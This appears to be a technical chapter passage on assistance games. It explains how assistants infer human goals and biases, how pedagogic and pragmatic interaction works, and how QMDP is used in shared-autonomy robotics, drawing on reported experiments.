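In the basic assistance game, the person knows $\theta$ from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person who has to learn it. The game builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, with unknown average rewards. The player has to balance trying new arms against using the best one so far.

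In the assistive version, the game draws the arms' payoffs $\theta$ from a prior that both players know. Each round then has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The robot pulls that arm or another one, based on all the suggestions and pulls so far.
3. The person sees the payoff, but the robot does not.

The score is regret, the total difference between the best arm's average reward and the average rewards of the chosen arms. A pair of players is consistent if their average regret per round goes to zero over time, which means that they eventually settle on the best arm.

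If the person already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can pull whichever arm the person has suggested most often, and its total expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. For two arms with average rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, Chan and colleagues' formula limits this regret to about 3.6 if the suggestions are right 70% of the time, and to about 60 if they are right 55% of the time. In an ordinary bandit, where the player has to learn which arm is best, regret keeps growing with the logarithm of time.

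A person who is still learning can also get useful help. Suppose they usually suggest the arm with the best average payoff so far. The robot can follow their most common suggestion but also try every arm occasionally, less and less often as the game goes on. The person then sees enough of each arm to identify the best one, so the pair is consistent.

The paper's central result is that a person and a robot can get stuck on the wrong arm for good if the robot ignores that the person is still learning. This can happen when the person always suggests the arm that looks best so far and the robot pulls the most common suggestion.

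Suppose, with invented numbers, that a visit to someone's usual café is worth 0.5, and a visit to a new one is worth 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. One person in five has a bad first visit to the new café and asks for the usual one the next day. A robot that books the most requested café, and breaks ties in favour of the latest request, books the usual one. The person learns nothing more about the new café and keeps asking for the usual one, losing 0.3 a day on average, indefinitely.

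This person would have got stuck without the robot too. But someone who picks a café at random one day in ten would, without the robot, return to the new café often enough to discover that it is better. The robot treats requests for the new café as slips because the usual one is ahead in the count. In most cases it never books the new café again, so the person doesn't make the visits that would have corrected their mistake.

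Someone who learns badly alone can also be easy to help. For example, a person might stay with an arm after it gives a reward and switch after it doesn't. Alone, this person keeps pulling bad arms forever. But if every reward is 1 or 0, the robot can infer the last reward from each suggestion, so it can play as well as the best possible bandit player. Chan and colleagues also show that if there are $N$ arms and the robot picks the wrong one with probability at most $f(t)$ at step $t$, the person's suggestions up to then must carry at least $(1 - f(t))\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about the best arm. With four arms and a 10% chance of error, that is 0.8 bits.

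Chan and colleagues tested these ideas with simulated people on a task with four arms and 50 rounds. They trained one robot for each kind of person, using a network with memory, and then paired every robot with every kind of person. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward compared with no help.

| How the person chooses | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes the person knows the best arm | Robot assumes the person usually picks the best arm so far |
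|---|---|---|---|
| Usually the best arm so far | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Stay after a win, switch after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling (in proportion to the chance of being best) | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Upper credible limit (favours promising but uncertain arms) | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index (a near-optimal learner) | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

Robots that assumed the person already knew the best arm did worse than no help in four of the five cases. Near-optimal learners did slightly worse even when the robot had the right model, because the training found only approximately optimal robots. In the last column, though, one fairly ordinary model of learning helped all four kinds of person who had room to improve. Not every model of learning works as a default, since the robot trained with the near-optimal learner made things worse for most of the others.

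The researchers also looked at the beliefs behind these failures. For three of the five kinds of learner, an observer that wrongly assumed the person knew the best arm gave the true payoffs a lower probability density after five suggestions than the prior had, so it would have done better to ignore the suggestions. A designer can run this check in any simulation, or with real people to whom the designer has assigned goals, but not in ordinary use, where the true $\theta$ is unknown.

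In another version, the robot could either pull an arm itself or let the person do it. Without being told to, the trained robot first tried all the arms so the person could see what they paid, then watched the person choose, and finally pulled the arm it judged best. A robot trained for someone who already knew the best arm skipped the first step.

Lawrence Chan reassessed the paper in 2026. He still thought that a helper should take people's learning into account. He considered the result about getting stuck the main contribution, but thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting. He would have replaced most of the other theorems with a simple test on real human data. The paper just uses reinforcement learning to find a good robot, so it leaves open how to build human learning into a practical algorithm. The experiments show that a wrong assumption about learning can hurt the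 robot's performance, but they cannot show how large the effect is with real people.

### Inferring the bias as well as the goal

If a designer knows roughly what kinds of mistakes people make, but not who makes them, the assistant can try to work this out as it goes. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, do this for an assistant that gives advice to someone it has no earlier data on. Let $\eta$ stand for the person's biases. The assistant keeps a joint belief over $\theta$ and $\eta$, and after suggesting $a'$ and seeing the person do $a$ in state $s$, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

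$$b'(\theta, \eta) \propto b(\theta, \eta)\,\pi_H(a \mid s, a', \theta, \eta).$$

The simulated person first chooses an action by a Boltzmann rule, then compares it with the assistant's suggestion and is more likely to switch if the suggestion seems better. The biases affect how good each option looks to the person, so if someone rejects a museum, the assistant has to consider both that they dislike museums and that something else put them off.

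In one test, the assistant helped simulated people plan a day trip from 100 possible sights. About half of them had an anchoring bias and refused to add any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. The assistant identified whether a person had this bias with 95% accuracy after two interactions. From 11 interactions onwards, it produced significantly better trips than versions that assumed everyone had the bias or that no one did.

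The other test was to manage stocks of three products. Some simulated managers overestimated demand and others underestimated it.

| Help given | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| None | 123.7 |
| Advice, assuming no bias | 175.5 |
| Advice, assuming pessimism | 173.3 |
| Advice, assuming optimism | 179.9 |
| Advice, inferring the bias | 185.5 |
| Full automation with the true reward | 187.6 |

Inferring the bias gave a small but statistically significant advantage. Most of the benefit came from having advice at all, since an assistant that ignored the bias still achieved more than four fifths of the improvement.

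This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the designers made normative assumptions when they told the assistant what form the bias could take and how common it was. The simulated people also came from the same family of models that the assistant used, so De Peuter and Kaski did not test the assistant on people with biases outside that family.

The method requires a lot of computation. The assistant plans each suggestion by simulating up to 750,000 sequences of future events, and an average day-trip run took about ten hours of processor time. The version that did not model the bias took just as long, so the computation is mainly for planning. A designer who uses reinforcement learning can do most of this computation during training, before the assistant is used, by drawing $\eta$ along with $\theta$ at the start of every training episode.

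But variety in training helps only if the assistant can tell people apart. Suppose that half of the simulated people in the cake-and-pie example are right 90% of the time and the other half 60%. A single reply is right 75% of the time on average, which is the accuracy at which asking stops being worthwhile. To do better, the assistant would need to ask several questions or have some other clue about whose replies to trust.

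De Peuter and Kaski argue that advice also limits the damage from a wrong model, because a person can reject a bad suggestion. Designers can learn from logged rejections too, but they need a baseline, such as how often people accept random suggestions. In the day-trip test, people accepted more suggestions as the assistant's estimates improved, then fewer after about ten interactions, although the estimates had not got worse. The trips were filling up, leaving fewer good suggestions. De Peuter and Kaski could tell because people also became less likely to accept random suggestions.

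Good advice can also do harm if the person follows only part of it. *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) gives an example with two choices. Going left at the start earns 0.5. Going right leads to a second choice, where right earns 1 and left loses 1. Without advice, an inexperienced user goes left and earns 0.5, but would choose at random if they reached the second choice.

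An assistant that ignores the user's habits recommends going right twice, because that is the best plan. Suppose the user accepts each suggestion with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Their expected reward is $(1-\alpha)/2 + \alpha^2$, which exceeds 0.5 only if $\alpha$ is greater than one half. At $\alpha = 0.25$ it is about 0.44, because the user sometimes follows the first suggestion and then ignores the second, when ignoring it is dangerous. A better assistant would suggest left to a user who rarely follows suggestions.

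Dieckow and Murena built an assistant that infers both how often a user accepts advice and what they do otherwise. In a simulated navigation task with strong hazards, it did as well as an assistant that was given this information in advance when users accepted at most 30% of suggestions. When users became less willing to listen over time and the assistant could stay silent, it saved its suggestions for the most important moments. In a separate test with fixed assumptions about the user, performance fell most when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the user would accept its advice. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested their assistant with people.

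## When the person adapts to the assistant

While an assistant learns about a person, the person also learns about the assistant. In the Minecraft game, a player who knocks one block off a wall may see the assistant remove the rest of the row. The next time a wall is too high, the player may break one block to get the assistant to remove the others. A player who wants just one gap may learn to wait until the assistant is busy elsewhere. A fixed human model does neither, because it chooses actions by the same rule however the assistant interprets them. Recordings of people working with a helper capture some of this adaptation, but only adaptation to that particular helper.

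### Best responses and optimal pairs

The training described so far looks for a best response to one given human policy. An optimal pair is a combination of human and assistant policies with the highest joint expected return $J$. Each policy in an optimal pair is a best response to the other, but two policies can be best responses to each other without being an optimal pair. For example, if a person presses buttons at random and the assistant ignores the buttons, neither can increase $J$ by changing alone, but changing together could increase it a lot.

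Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example with paperclips and staples to show that the robot's best response to someone acting alone need not belong to an optimal pair of policies. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Someone acting alone makes two of whichever item they value more, and one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. The robot's best response is to make 90 of whichever item the person made twice, or 50 of each if the person made one of each.

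Now suppose the person knows how the robot will respond, and $\theta$ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02, and the robot follows them with 90 more, worth 45.9. One of each is worth only 1, but the robot follows it with 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 at first and gains 4.1 from the robot's reply. This choice is better whenever $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. The robot's best replies stay the same, so each player is now responding optimally to the other.

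Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the improvement is small, from 69 to about 69.3. But only people who value the two items almost equally benefit, and for them the improvement can reach nearly 11%.

The same paper includes a larger test in simulation. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of an episode. The robot then started from a random square and had to collect reward by itself. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest near a known point on the map, and $\theta$ was the list of weights. The robot estimated $\theta$ with a standard form of inverse reinforcement learning that treats the demonstrator as an expert acting alone.

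The researchers compared two demonstrators. The expert went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. The teacher chose the path $\tau$ that maximized

$$\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta - \eta\,\|\phi_\theta - \phi(\tau)\|^2,$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ gives the feature totals along the path, $\phi_\theta$ gives the totals that the robot would expect on average from someone with weights $\theta$, and $\eta$ sets the importance of teaching relative to collecting reward. In the example they show, the map has two areas of high reward. The expert's path taught the robot where the best square was but little else, while the teacher visited both areas.

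The robot expected an expert, but over 500 random values of $\theta$ it lost less reward after watching the teacher than after watching the expert, and its estimate of the reward was closer to the truth. The difference was highly significant for every measure. The teacher did best with a robot that expected some mistakes. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from any path, and one that expected perfection could not distinguish between the many values of $\theta$ with the same best path.

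No real people took part in that test, but Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) found in *Showing versus Doing* that people do change their behaviour to signal their goals when they are teaching. Standard inverse reinforcement learning also learned more from people showing a task than from people just doing it.

### Pedagogic and pragmatic play

A pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what they will tell the assistant. A pragmatic assistant interprets actions as choices made for that purpose, much as a listener draws conclusions from what a speaker could have said but didn't. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, write the two policies as a pair of equations. If $b$ is the robot's belief and the human sees the robot's action $a^R$ before choosing her own, then

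$$\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\right),$$

$$b'(\theta) \propto b(\theta)\,\pi_H(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta).$$

The first is the Boltzmann formula, except that the value $Q$ now depends on the robot's belief. An action can be valuable because it corrects a false belief, even if it does nothing for the meal. The human gets no separate reward for teaching, so they teach only to the extent that a better-informed robot will be more useful.

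The equations are circular, because the value of an action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on the action's value. Fisac and colleagues look for a fixed point, where the human's choices and the robot's interpretations are consistent with each other, and work backwards from the last step of the task.

In one example, a human wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. At her second turn, she waits. A robot that assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe learns too little from her waiting to work out what she wants. A pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, and concludes that she wants soup. The human takes the same actions in both cases, so the different outcomes come entirely from how the robot interprets them.

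They also computed how often the pair would make the right meal when there were four possible recipes.

| Human's rationality | Human acts alone, robot expects this | Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 1$ | 24% | 29% |
| $\beta = 2.5$ | 38% | 70% |
| $\beta = 5$ | 46% | 97% |
| No mistakes | 71% | 100% |

Teaching barely helps when the human acts almost at random, since her signals are then random too.

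Malik and colleagues found a much cheaper way to compute such solutions than the older method, in which an imaginary coordinator considers every rule the human might follow. Their method uses the fact that the human knows everything. Let $\sigma$ be a plan for the robot, consisting of an action $a^R$ now and a further plan $\sigma(a^H)$ for each thing the human might do. If the program has already evaluated the further plans, it can work out what each human action is worth to someone with a given $\theta$:

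$$Q_H(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \alpha_{\sigma(a^H)}(s', \theta).$$

Here $\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta)$ is the expected return from following plan $\sigma$ when the goal is $\theta$. These values show how the human would act, so the program doesn't need to try every rule she might follow. It computes the value of the current plan from

$$\alpha_\sigma(s, \theta) = R(s, \theta) + \gamma \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid Q_H)\; Q_H(s, \theta, a^H, \sigma).$$

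The method modifies the Bellman update, the standard recursion that computes the value of one step from the values of the next. At the start, the robot picks the plan with the highest average value under its prior. The method works for any rule that turns the values $Q_H$ into probabilities of actions, including the Boltzmann rule, so the human doesn't have to be perfectly rational.

The new method solved a problem with two ingredients and three recipes in 0.11 seconds, compared with 395 seconds for the older method. With four or more recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one solved problems with up to six recipes in under half a second. Larger games still need approximate methods.

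In the solution for two recipes and three ingredients, a human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, which the sandwich doesn't need. A human who wants a sandwich does nothing on her first turn, because any ingredient for the sandwich could also go in the soup. Waiting wastes a turn, but the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, since she would have started with tomatoes if she wanted soup.

Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study in which 12 people cooked with two virtual robots, one that expected teaching and one that expected people to act alone. Across all tasks, the difference in success was not quite significant (p = 0.08). With five recipes, the most tested, the robot that expected teaching did significantly better, and 10 of the 12 participants preferred it. But the researchers introduced the robots as a "student" and an "observer", which could have influenced this preference.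 Each task lasted only two steps, and most participants were men with technical backgrounds. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots.

### A belief that cannot rise high enough

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a building task small enough to solve by hand. A person and an assistant take turns placing four blocks, and the assistant knows that the person wants one of two shapes. After two turns, one block stands on top of another. The low shape needs two more blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the assistant places the fourth. The reward is +1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

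Suppose that the assistant expects the person to act as if alone and to make no mistakes. Someone who wants the low shape always places the third block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can place the last two blocks in either order, so the assistant expects them to start at the side half the time. If $b$ is its belief in the low shape beforehand, its belief after seeing a block at the side is

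$$\frac{b \times 1}{b \times 1 + (1-b) \times \tfrac{1}{2}} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

No action by the person can produce a higher belief in the low shape than this. If $b$ is 0.2, this belief is one third, so the assistant still thinks the tall shape is more likely and puts the last block on top. If the person instead places the third block on top, the assistant becomes certain that they want the tall shape and finishes it with a block at the side. The person gets the tall shape either way, and the same is true whenever $b$ is below one third, because $2b/(1+b)$ is then below one half.

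Assuming that the person is more rational cannot remove this limit, because it applies even to someone who makes no mistakes. The limit arises because a block at the side is a good move for both shapes.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the limit with one round of reasoning about teaching. The assistant first models a simpler assistant, which predicts that the person will act alone. This simpler assistant usually, but not always, takes the action it rates highest. The real assistant then works out how a person would teach the simpler one, and interprets the real person's action as coming from such a teacher.

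With $b = 0.2$ and a moderate amount of randomness (the paper's $\beta^R = 1$), the simpler assistant follows a block at the side with another one 34% of the time, and a block on top with another one 12% of the time. The expected rewards are as follows.

| Person wants | Third block at the side | Third block on top |
|---|---|---|
| Low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| Tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now prefers to place a block on top, because that makes the simpler assistant less likely to go wrong. A perfectly rational teacher therefore places a block at the side only when they want the low shape. Seeing that one action can raise the real assistant's probability that the teacher wants the low shape from 20% to 100%.

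This certainty depends on how reliable the person is. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with these values, a block at the side raises the assistant's belief to about 42% when $\beta$ is 2, 71% when it is 5, and 95% when it is 10. At $\beta = 2$, the assistant would still build the wrong shape. The certainty also depends on how random the imagined assistant is. If that assistant always took its best action, it would build the tall shape whatever the person did, and the person would have no reason to prefer either move. As it becomes less random, the person's preference shrinks towards zero, and the person must be more rational to act on it.

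The researchers prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair in games they call action-separable. These games meet two conditions. First, no two goals share a best teaching action. Second, after the signal, the pair can still earn as much reward as if the assistant had known the goal from the start. The block task meets both conditions. The paperclip task fails the second, because the person with $\theta = 0.49$ gives up 0.02 in reward to send the signal. A game with more goals than human actions cannot meet the first condition.

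Their algorithm checks the conditions and returns the list of signals. Its running time is proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, human actions and assistant actions. They tested it only by calculation, on the block task. As the simulated person became more rational, the ordinary assistant's belief levelled off at $2b/(1+b)$, while the pragmatic assistant's approached 1 from every prior they tried. Nobody has yet tested whether real people would use the signals.

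### If the person isn't teaching

A pragmatic assistant assumes the person is teaching it, so it draws strong conclusions from small choices, which is dangerous if the choices meant nothing. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on grass. Someone who doesn't mind and isn't teaching might take a path over the grass or an equally short one along the pavement. A teacher who doesn't mind would always cross the grass to show that it's allowed. When a person takes the pavement, a pragmatic robot therefore becomes much more certain that grass is forbidden than a literal robot, which assumes the person isn't teaching.

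They prove that one kind of mismatch is never better than the other. Let $H_A$ be a human who acts alone and $R_A$ the robot's best response to that human. Let $H_T$ be a human who teaches $R_A$, and $R_T$ the best response to the teacher. Then in any game where both players share a reward,

$$J(H_T, R_T) \ge J(H_T, R_A) \ge J(H_A, R_A) \ge J(H_A, R_T).$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is a best response to its own human. The middle one holds because the teacher does at least as well with $R_A$ as someone acting alone does. So a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with someone who isn't teaching.

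The block task shows what is at stake. With $b = 0.2$, and players who make no mistakes, the pair builds the wrong shape this often:

| | Literal assistant | Pragmatic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 20% | 0% |
| Person acts alone | 20% | 40% |

The literal assistant always builds the tall shape, so it fails the one person in five who wants the low one. Half of the people who want the tall shape but aren't teaching happen to start at the side, and the pragmatic assistant fails them. The two assistants do equally well if half of all people teach. If $b$ is above one third, the choice of assistant makes no difference, because both respond to each move in the same way.

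Milli and Dragan tested the inequality on demonstrations by 60 people from an experiment by Ho and colleagues. Participants moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also receive the learner's points. This second group tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles.

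As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But when people were teaching, the literal robot guessed the reward slightly more often than the pragmatic one, though not significantly. The pragmatic robot did better with simulated teachers, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

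Part of the explanation is that some people didn't teach when asked to. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the participants in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways.

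Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted the teachers better did not help. Milli and Dragan prove that a better predictor can be worse at inferring goals. For example, suppose that three of nine people want cake and six want pie. Two of the first group ask for cake, four of the second ask for pie, and the other three say "either". An accurate model has a third of each group saying "either", so if the assistant's prior is even, that reply leaves it at 50% for each dish. A worse model that raises the pie group's share to two thirds moves the assistant to 67% for pie. This is correct, since two of the three people who said "either" wanted pie, but only because the error in the model cancels the error in the prior.

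Other simulations suggest that a robot may lose little by expecting a teacher. Malik and colleagues paired robots with a human who acted as if she were alone and made no mistakes. Two robots that expected teaching made the right meal 74% and 69% of the time, compared with 70% and 67% for two that didn't. Whether the human taught mattered more than whether the robot expected it. When she taught, and either she made no mistakes or the robot expected teaching, all but one combination of human and robot succeeded at least 96% of the time.

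Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to Milli and Dragan that a pragmatic robot responds more to what people do, whether or not its model is accurate, and so gives them more control over the result. In the block task, someone who learns how the pragmatic assistant interprets moves can get either shape, but learning how the literal assistant interprets them doesn't help someone who wants the low shape. This argument is about what people could achieve once they understand the assistant. Milli and Dragan measured what happens when people don't adjust to it, and the reply offers no new evidence about how people behave. A designer has more reason to choose the literal assistant if strangers will use it briefly, and the pragmatic one if people will practise with it.

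### Training both players together

Researchers can also search for a good pair of strategies by using reinforcement learning to train a simulated human and an assistant together. Mark Woodward, Chelsea Finn and Karol Hausman did this in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, where two agents gather objects on a grid and only one knows which class to collect. Both agents started without any strategy, received the same reward, and could communicate only by moving.

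The simulated human learned to teach the assistant when doing so raised the pair's score. When each of its moves carried a penalty of 0.4, it made one or two informative moves, or stayed still if that was informative enough, and left the collecting to the assistant. The pair averaged 3.6 points, of which the assistant earned 3.2, while a simulated human trained to work alone averaged 1.2. In another version, each agent could see only the squares next to it, and the assistant followed the simulated human until a move revealed the goal.

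The agents developed a form of question and answer. The researchers let the assistant see the goal in half the episodes, so the human had less reason to volunteer information. An assistant that didn't know the goal moved to where the human could see it. The human then approached until it could see the object, and took one more step only if the assistant should collect it.

For the test with real people, the agents learned from images of the grid. Ten participants each played 20 games with one of ten trained assistants and 20 games alone. They averaged 4.2 points with help and 3.8 without, a significant improvement. The assistants' original partners averaged 4.6 with them. In 12% of the games with people, the assistant misread what the person wanted and collected only the wrong kind of object. Excluding those games, people averaged 4.7, about the same as the original partners.

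The main risk of joint training is that the agents can develop private conventions that work well between them but mean nothing to anyone else. In the version with limited sight, each trained pair always made its first move in the same direction, but the direction differed from one training run to the next. Fisac and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example of two buttons. A blue button could mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red one", and either convention is optimal if both players follow it. A person would expect the first, but nothing in the shared reward favours it. Woodward and colleagues suggest training each assistant with a population of partners, which would make a private code harder to maintain. Training could also start from how people already behave. The block-building method does this in a simple way, by basing its signals on what someone acting alone would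 do.

### Learning over many rounds

A person and an assistant who work together repeatedly could develop a convention. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study this as a game of $T$ rounds. In each round, the person sees the current preference $\theta$ and acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both see the reward. Assistants in ordinary use usually don't see the reward.

They measure success by assistance regret, the gap between the reward the players earn and a fraction $\alpha$ of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned:

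$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_R} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_R; \theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

Searching through every pair of policies is impractical. With ten recipes and four actions for each player, there are $4^{10} \times 4^4$ pairs, or about 268 million. But an assistant policy can be treated as a menu that lists one response for each human action. A person who knows the menu picks the best item for the current $\theta$, so the problem reduces to choosing a good menu. Adding an item helps less when the menu is already good. This property is called submodularity, and efficient algorithms can approximately maximize functions that have it.

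These algorithms guarantee about 63% (exactly $1 - 1/e$) of the best possible reward. If the best pair would average 0.9 per round, the guaranteed average approaches 0.57. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and particular games may be much easier.

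The players also have to find a good pair without a coordinator. In the proposed solution, the person runs an algorithm that plans for both players, then follows the human half of the plan. The assistant doesn't know its half, so it learns it by trial and error, with a separate learner for each human action. It has to learn again whenever the plan changes. This works if the person changes plans rarely and the assistant adapts quickly.

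The total regret then grows no faster than about $T^{3/4}$. The average per round shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code in which a sequence of human actions stands for an assistant policy, the total grows like $T^{1/2}$, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. Nobody knows whether players can reach this faster rate without first agreeing on a code.

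People are unlikely to follow such an algorithm, though they may be stable in the way it requires. Zhu (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users and found that people's ways of phrasing requests form early and settle quickly. But the algorithm also needs the person to switch when a better plan appears, and these users explored less than an open-ended chat would allow. Other evidence is scarce. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of the field, found only seven works in which people and AI systems adapted to each other, and almost none that measured whether this improved their joint performance over time. The theory also covers only rounds in which each player takes one action, so it does not yet apply to a task like building a house, which takes hundreds of actions towards a single goal.

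## Training the assistant's policy

For a task as long as building a house, designers usually return to a fixed human model and search for a good response to it. An exact search would have to consider every belief the assistant might form, so practical methods approximate it. The methods that need the least computation do hardly any planning, and they work well when a person's actions soon reveal the goal. Harder problems need a trained network, but in Minecraft a standard training method produced an assistant that did nothing.

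### One-step rules

Fern and colleagues proved a guarantee for a very simple rule in a restricted kind of problem. At each step, the assistant offers help with one action the person might take next, such as opening one of four doors. If that action suits the person's goal, they accept the help and the pair earns a reward of 1. Otherwise, the person carries on as they would have anyway, at no loss to either.

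The assistant crosses off every goal that the person's actions have ruled out, keeps the prior weights of the others, and offers the help that suits the largest total weight. Each rejected offer then removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the offer suited half or more, the rejection rules out all of those goals. If it suited less than half, whatever the person did instead suits no more than the offer did, so less than half remains. A goal with prior probability $p$ can therefore survive at most $\log_2(1/p)$ rejections, and the expected number of rejections is at most the entropy of the prior:

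$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\log_2\frac{1}{p(\theta)}.$$

With 226 equally likely goals, the person rejects at most seven offers, however long the episode lasts. If the designer assumes the wrong prior over goals, the limit on the expected number of rejections rises by the KL divergence between the true prior and the assumed one. For example, if people are evenly divided between two goals but the designer assumes that 90% want the first, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.7.

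This guarantee requires bad offers to be harmless. An open door that leads the wrong way costs the person nothing, but a misplaced block has to come down again. For the general case, Fern and colleagues used a rule called QMDP, which weighs possible gains against possible losses:

$$H(s, a^R) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, Q_\theta(s, a^R).$$

$Q_\theta(s, a^R)$ is the expected return if the assistant took action $a^R$ now and knew $\theta$ from the next step onwards. The designer solves one ordinary MDP for each goal, and the assistant averages the results over its belief. This is much easier than solving the POMDP. If it still takes too long, a program can simulate the person finishing the task alone after a single action by the assistant, and use the average return in place of $Q_\theta$.

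Twelve computer science students tried both versions in two games. In the first, they crossed a grid of 49 squares to collect something such as wood or gold, and had to open a door to leave each square. The assistant could open doors for them. In the second, they cooked one of eight recipes. The assistant could fetch, mix and heat ingredients, but not pour them, because pouring was irreversible.

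| Game | What the assistant expects after its next action | Actions saved |
|---|---|---|
| Doors | it will know the goal and keep helping | 51% |
| Doors | the person will finish alone | 55% |
| Kitchen | it will know the goal and keep helping | 54% |
| Kitchen | the person will finish alone | 64% |

The savings are relative to the fewest actions a person would need without help, so they understate the benefit to people who took roundabout routes. In the first game, opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the kitchen, the assistant that expected to know the goal held back until one recipe was much more likely than the others. The other assistant acted sooner, perhaps because it planned as if it would never get another chance to help.

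Fern and colleagues also tested the second version on 810 recorded requests to open or save files, with a simulated user and 226 folders. With an existing system that suggested three folders once per request, the user needed 1.37 clicks on average. The new assistant considered every folder and revised its suggestions after each click, reducing the average to 1.23.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

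QMDP suits robot arms because the person steers all the time, which gives the robot continual evidence about the goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) uses QMDP, which it calls hindsight optimization, to help people move an arm towards an object. The robot adds its own movement to the person's, choosing whatever works best on average over its belief about the goal. It never acts just to gain information. The researchers accepted this limitation because the steering already provides information, and because they thought people would find constant questions frustrating.

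*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) compared QMDP with a method that helps only once it is confident about a single goal. Ten people with experience in robotics used both to pick up objects from a table. With QMDP they were faster and moved the joysticks less, but felt less in control. They tended to prefer the other method, though the difference was not significant. One participant still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

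In the second experiment, people had the harder task of guiding a fork to a piece of food. Among the 22 people in the analysis, QMDP was faster than the more cautious method, succeeded more often and required less effort. People still felt less in control with QMDP, but this time they ranked it higher. The cautious method's prediction of the goal was uncertain 69% of the time, so it gave little help at the start, when people had to turn the fork to face downwards. QMDP could help with that at once because every piece of food required it.

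This is the same kind of hedging as making Alice's pie crust before she has chosen a filling. QMDP can plan to make the crust, but it assigns no value to asking Alice about the filling.

### Why QMDP can wait forever

In the cake-and-pie example, 70% of people want cake, asking a question lowers the reward by 0.1, and replies are right nine times in ten. Suppose the assistant can also wait, which lowers the reward by 0.05, and the person reveals nothing in the meantime. QMDP calculates the value of each action as if the assistant will know the right dish at the next step whatever it does now, so the values of asking and waiting both include the full point for the dish.

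| Action now | Value according to QMDP | Actual value, if the assistant then acts as well as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Make cake | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Ask | 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Wait | 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 | 0.65 |

The assistant waits, learns nothing, and faces the same choice again. After 14 steps it has lost 0.7, as much as it would have earned by asking at the start, and it still prefers to wait. It might keep waiting even if the person said "cake" without being asked. If such remarks were as reliable as replies, making cake would be worth 0.909, which is less than 0.95. The assistant would cook only if it was at least 97.5% sure of the dish.

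The assistant can plan several steps correctly and use QMDP only to value what comes after them. Planning more steps helps, but each extra step lowers the apparent value of waiting by only 0.05. If the rules allow one question, the assistant must plan four steps ahead before it prefers to ask, and eight steps ahead before it will also cook after a reply of "pie".

In simulations of the game with doors, Fern and colleagues found that looking ahead raised the savings from 54% to 62%, but also raised the time to choose an action from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. In the kitchen simulations, looking ahead made no significant difference. Both results suggest that the simulated people revealed their goals quickly, which makes QMDP's assumption fairly harmless.

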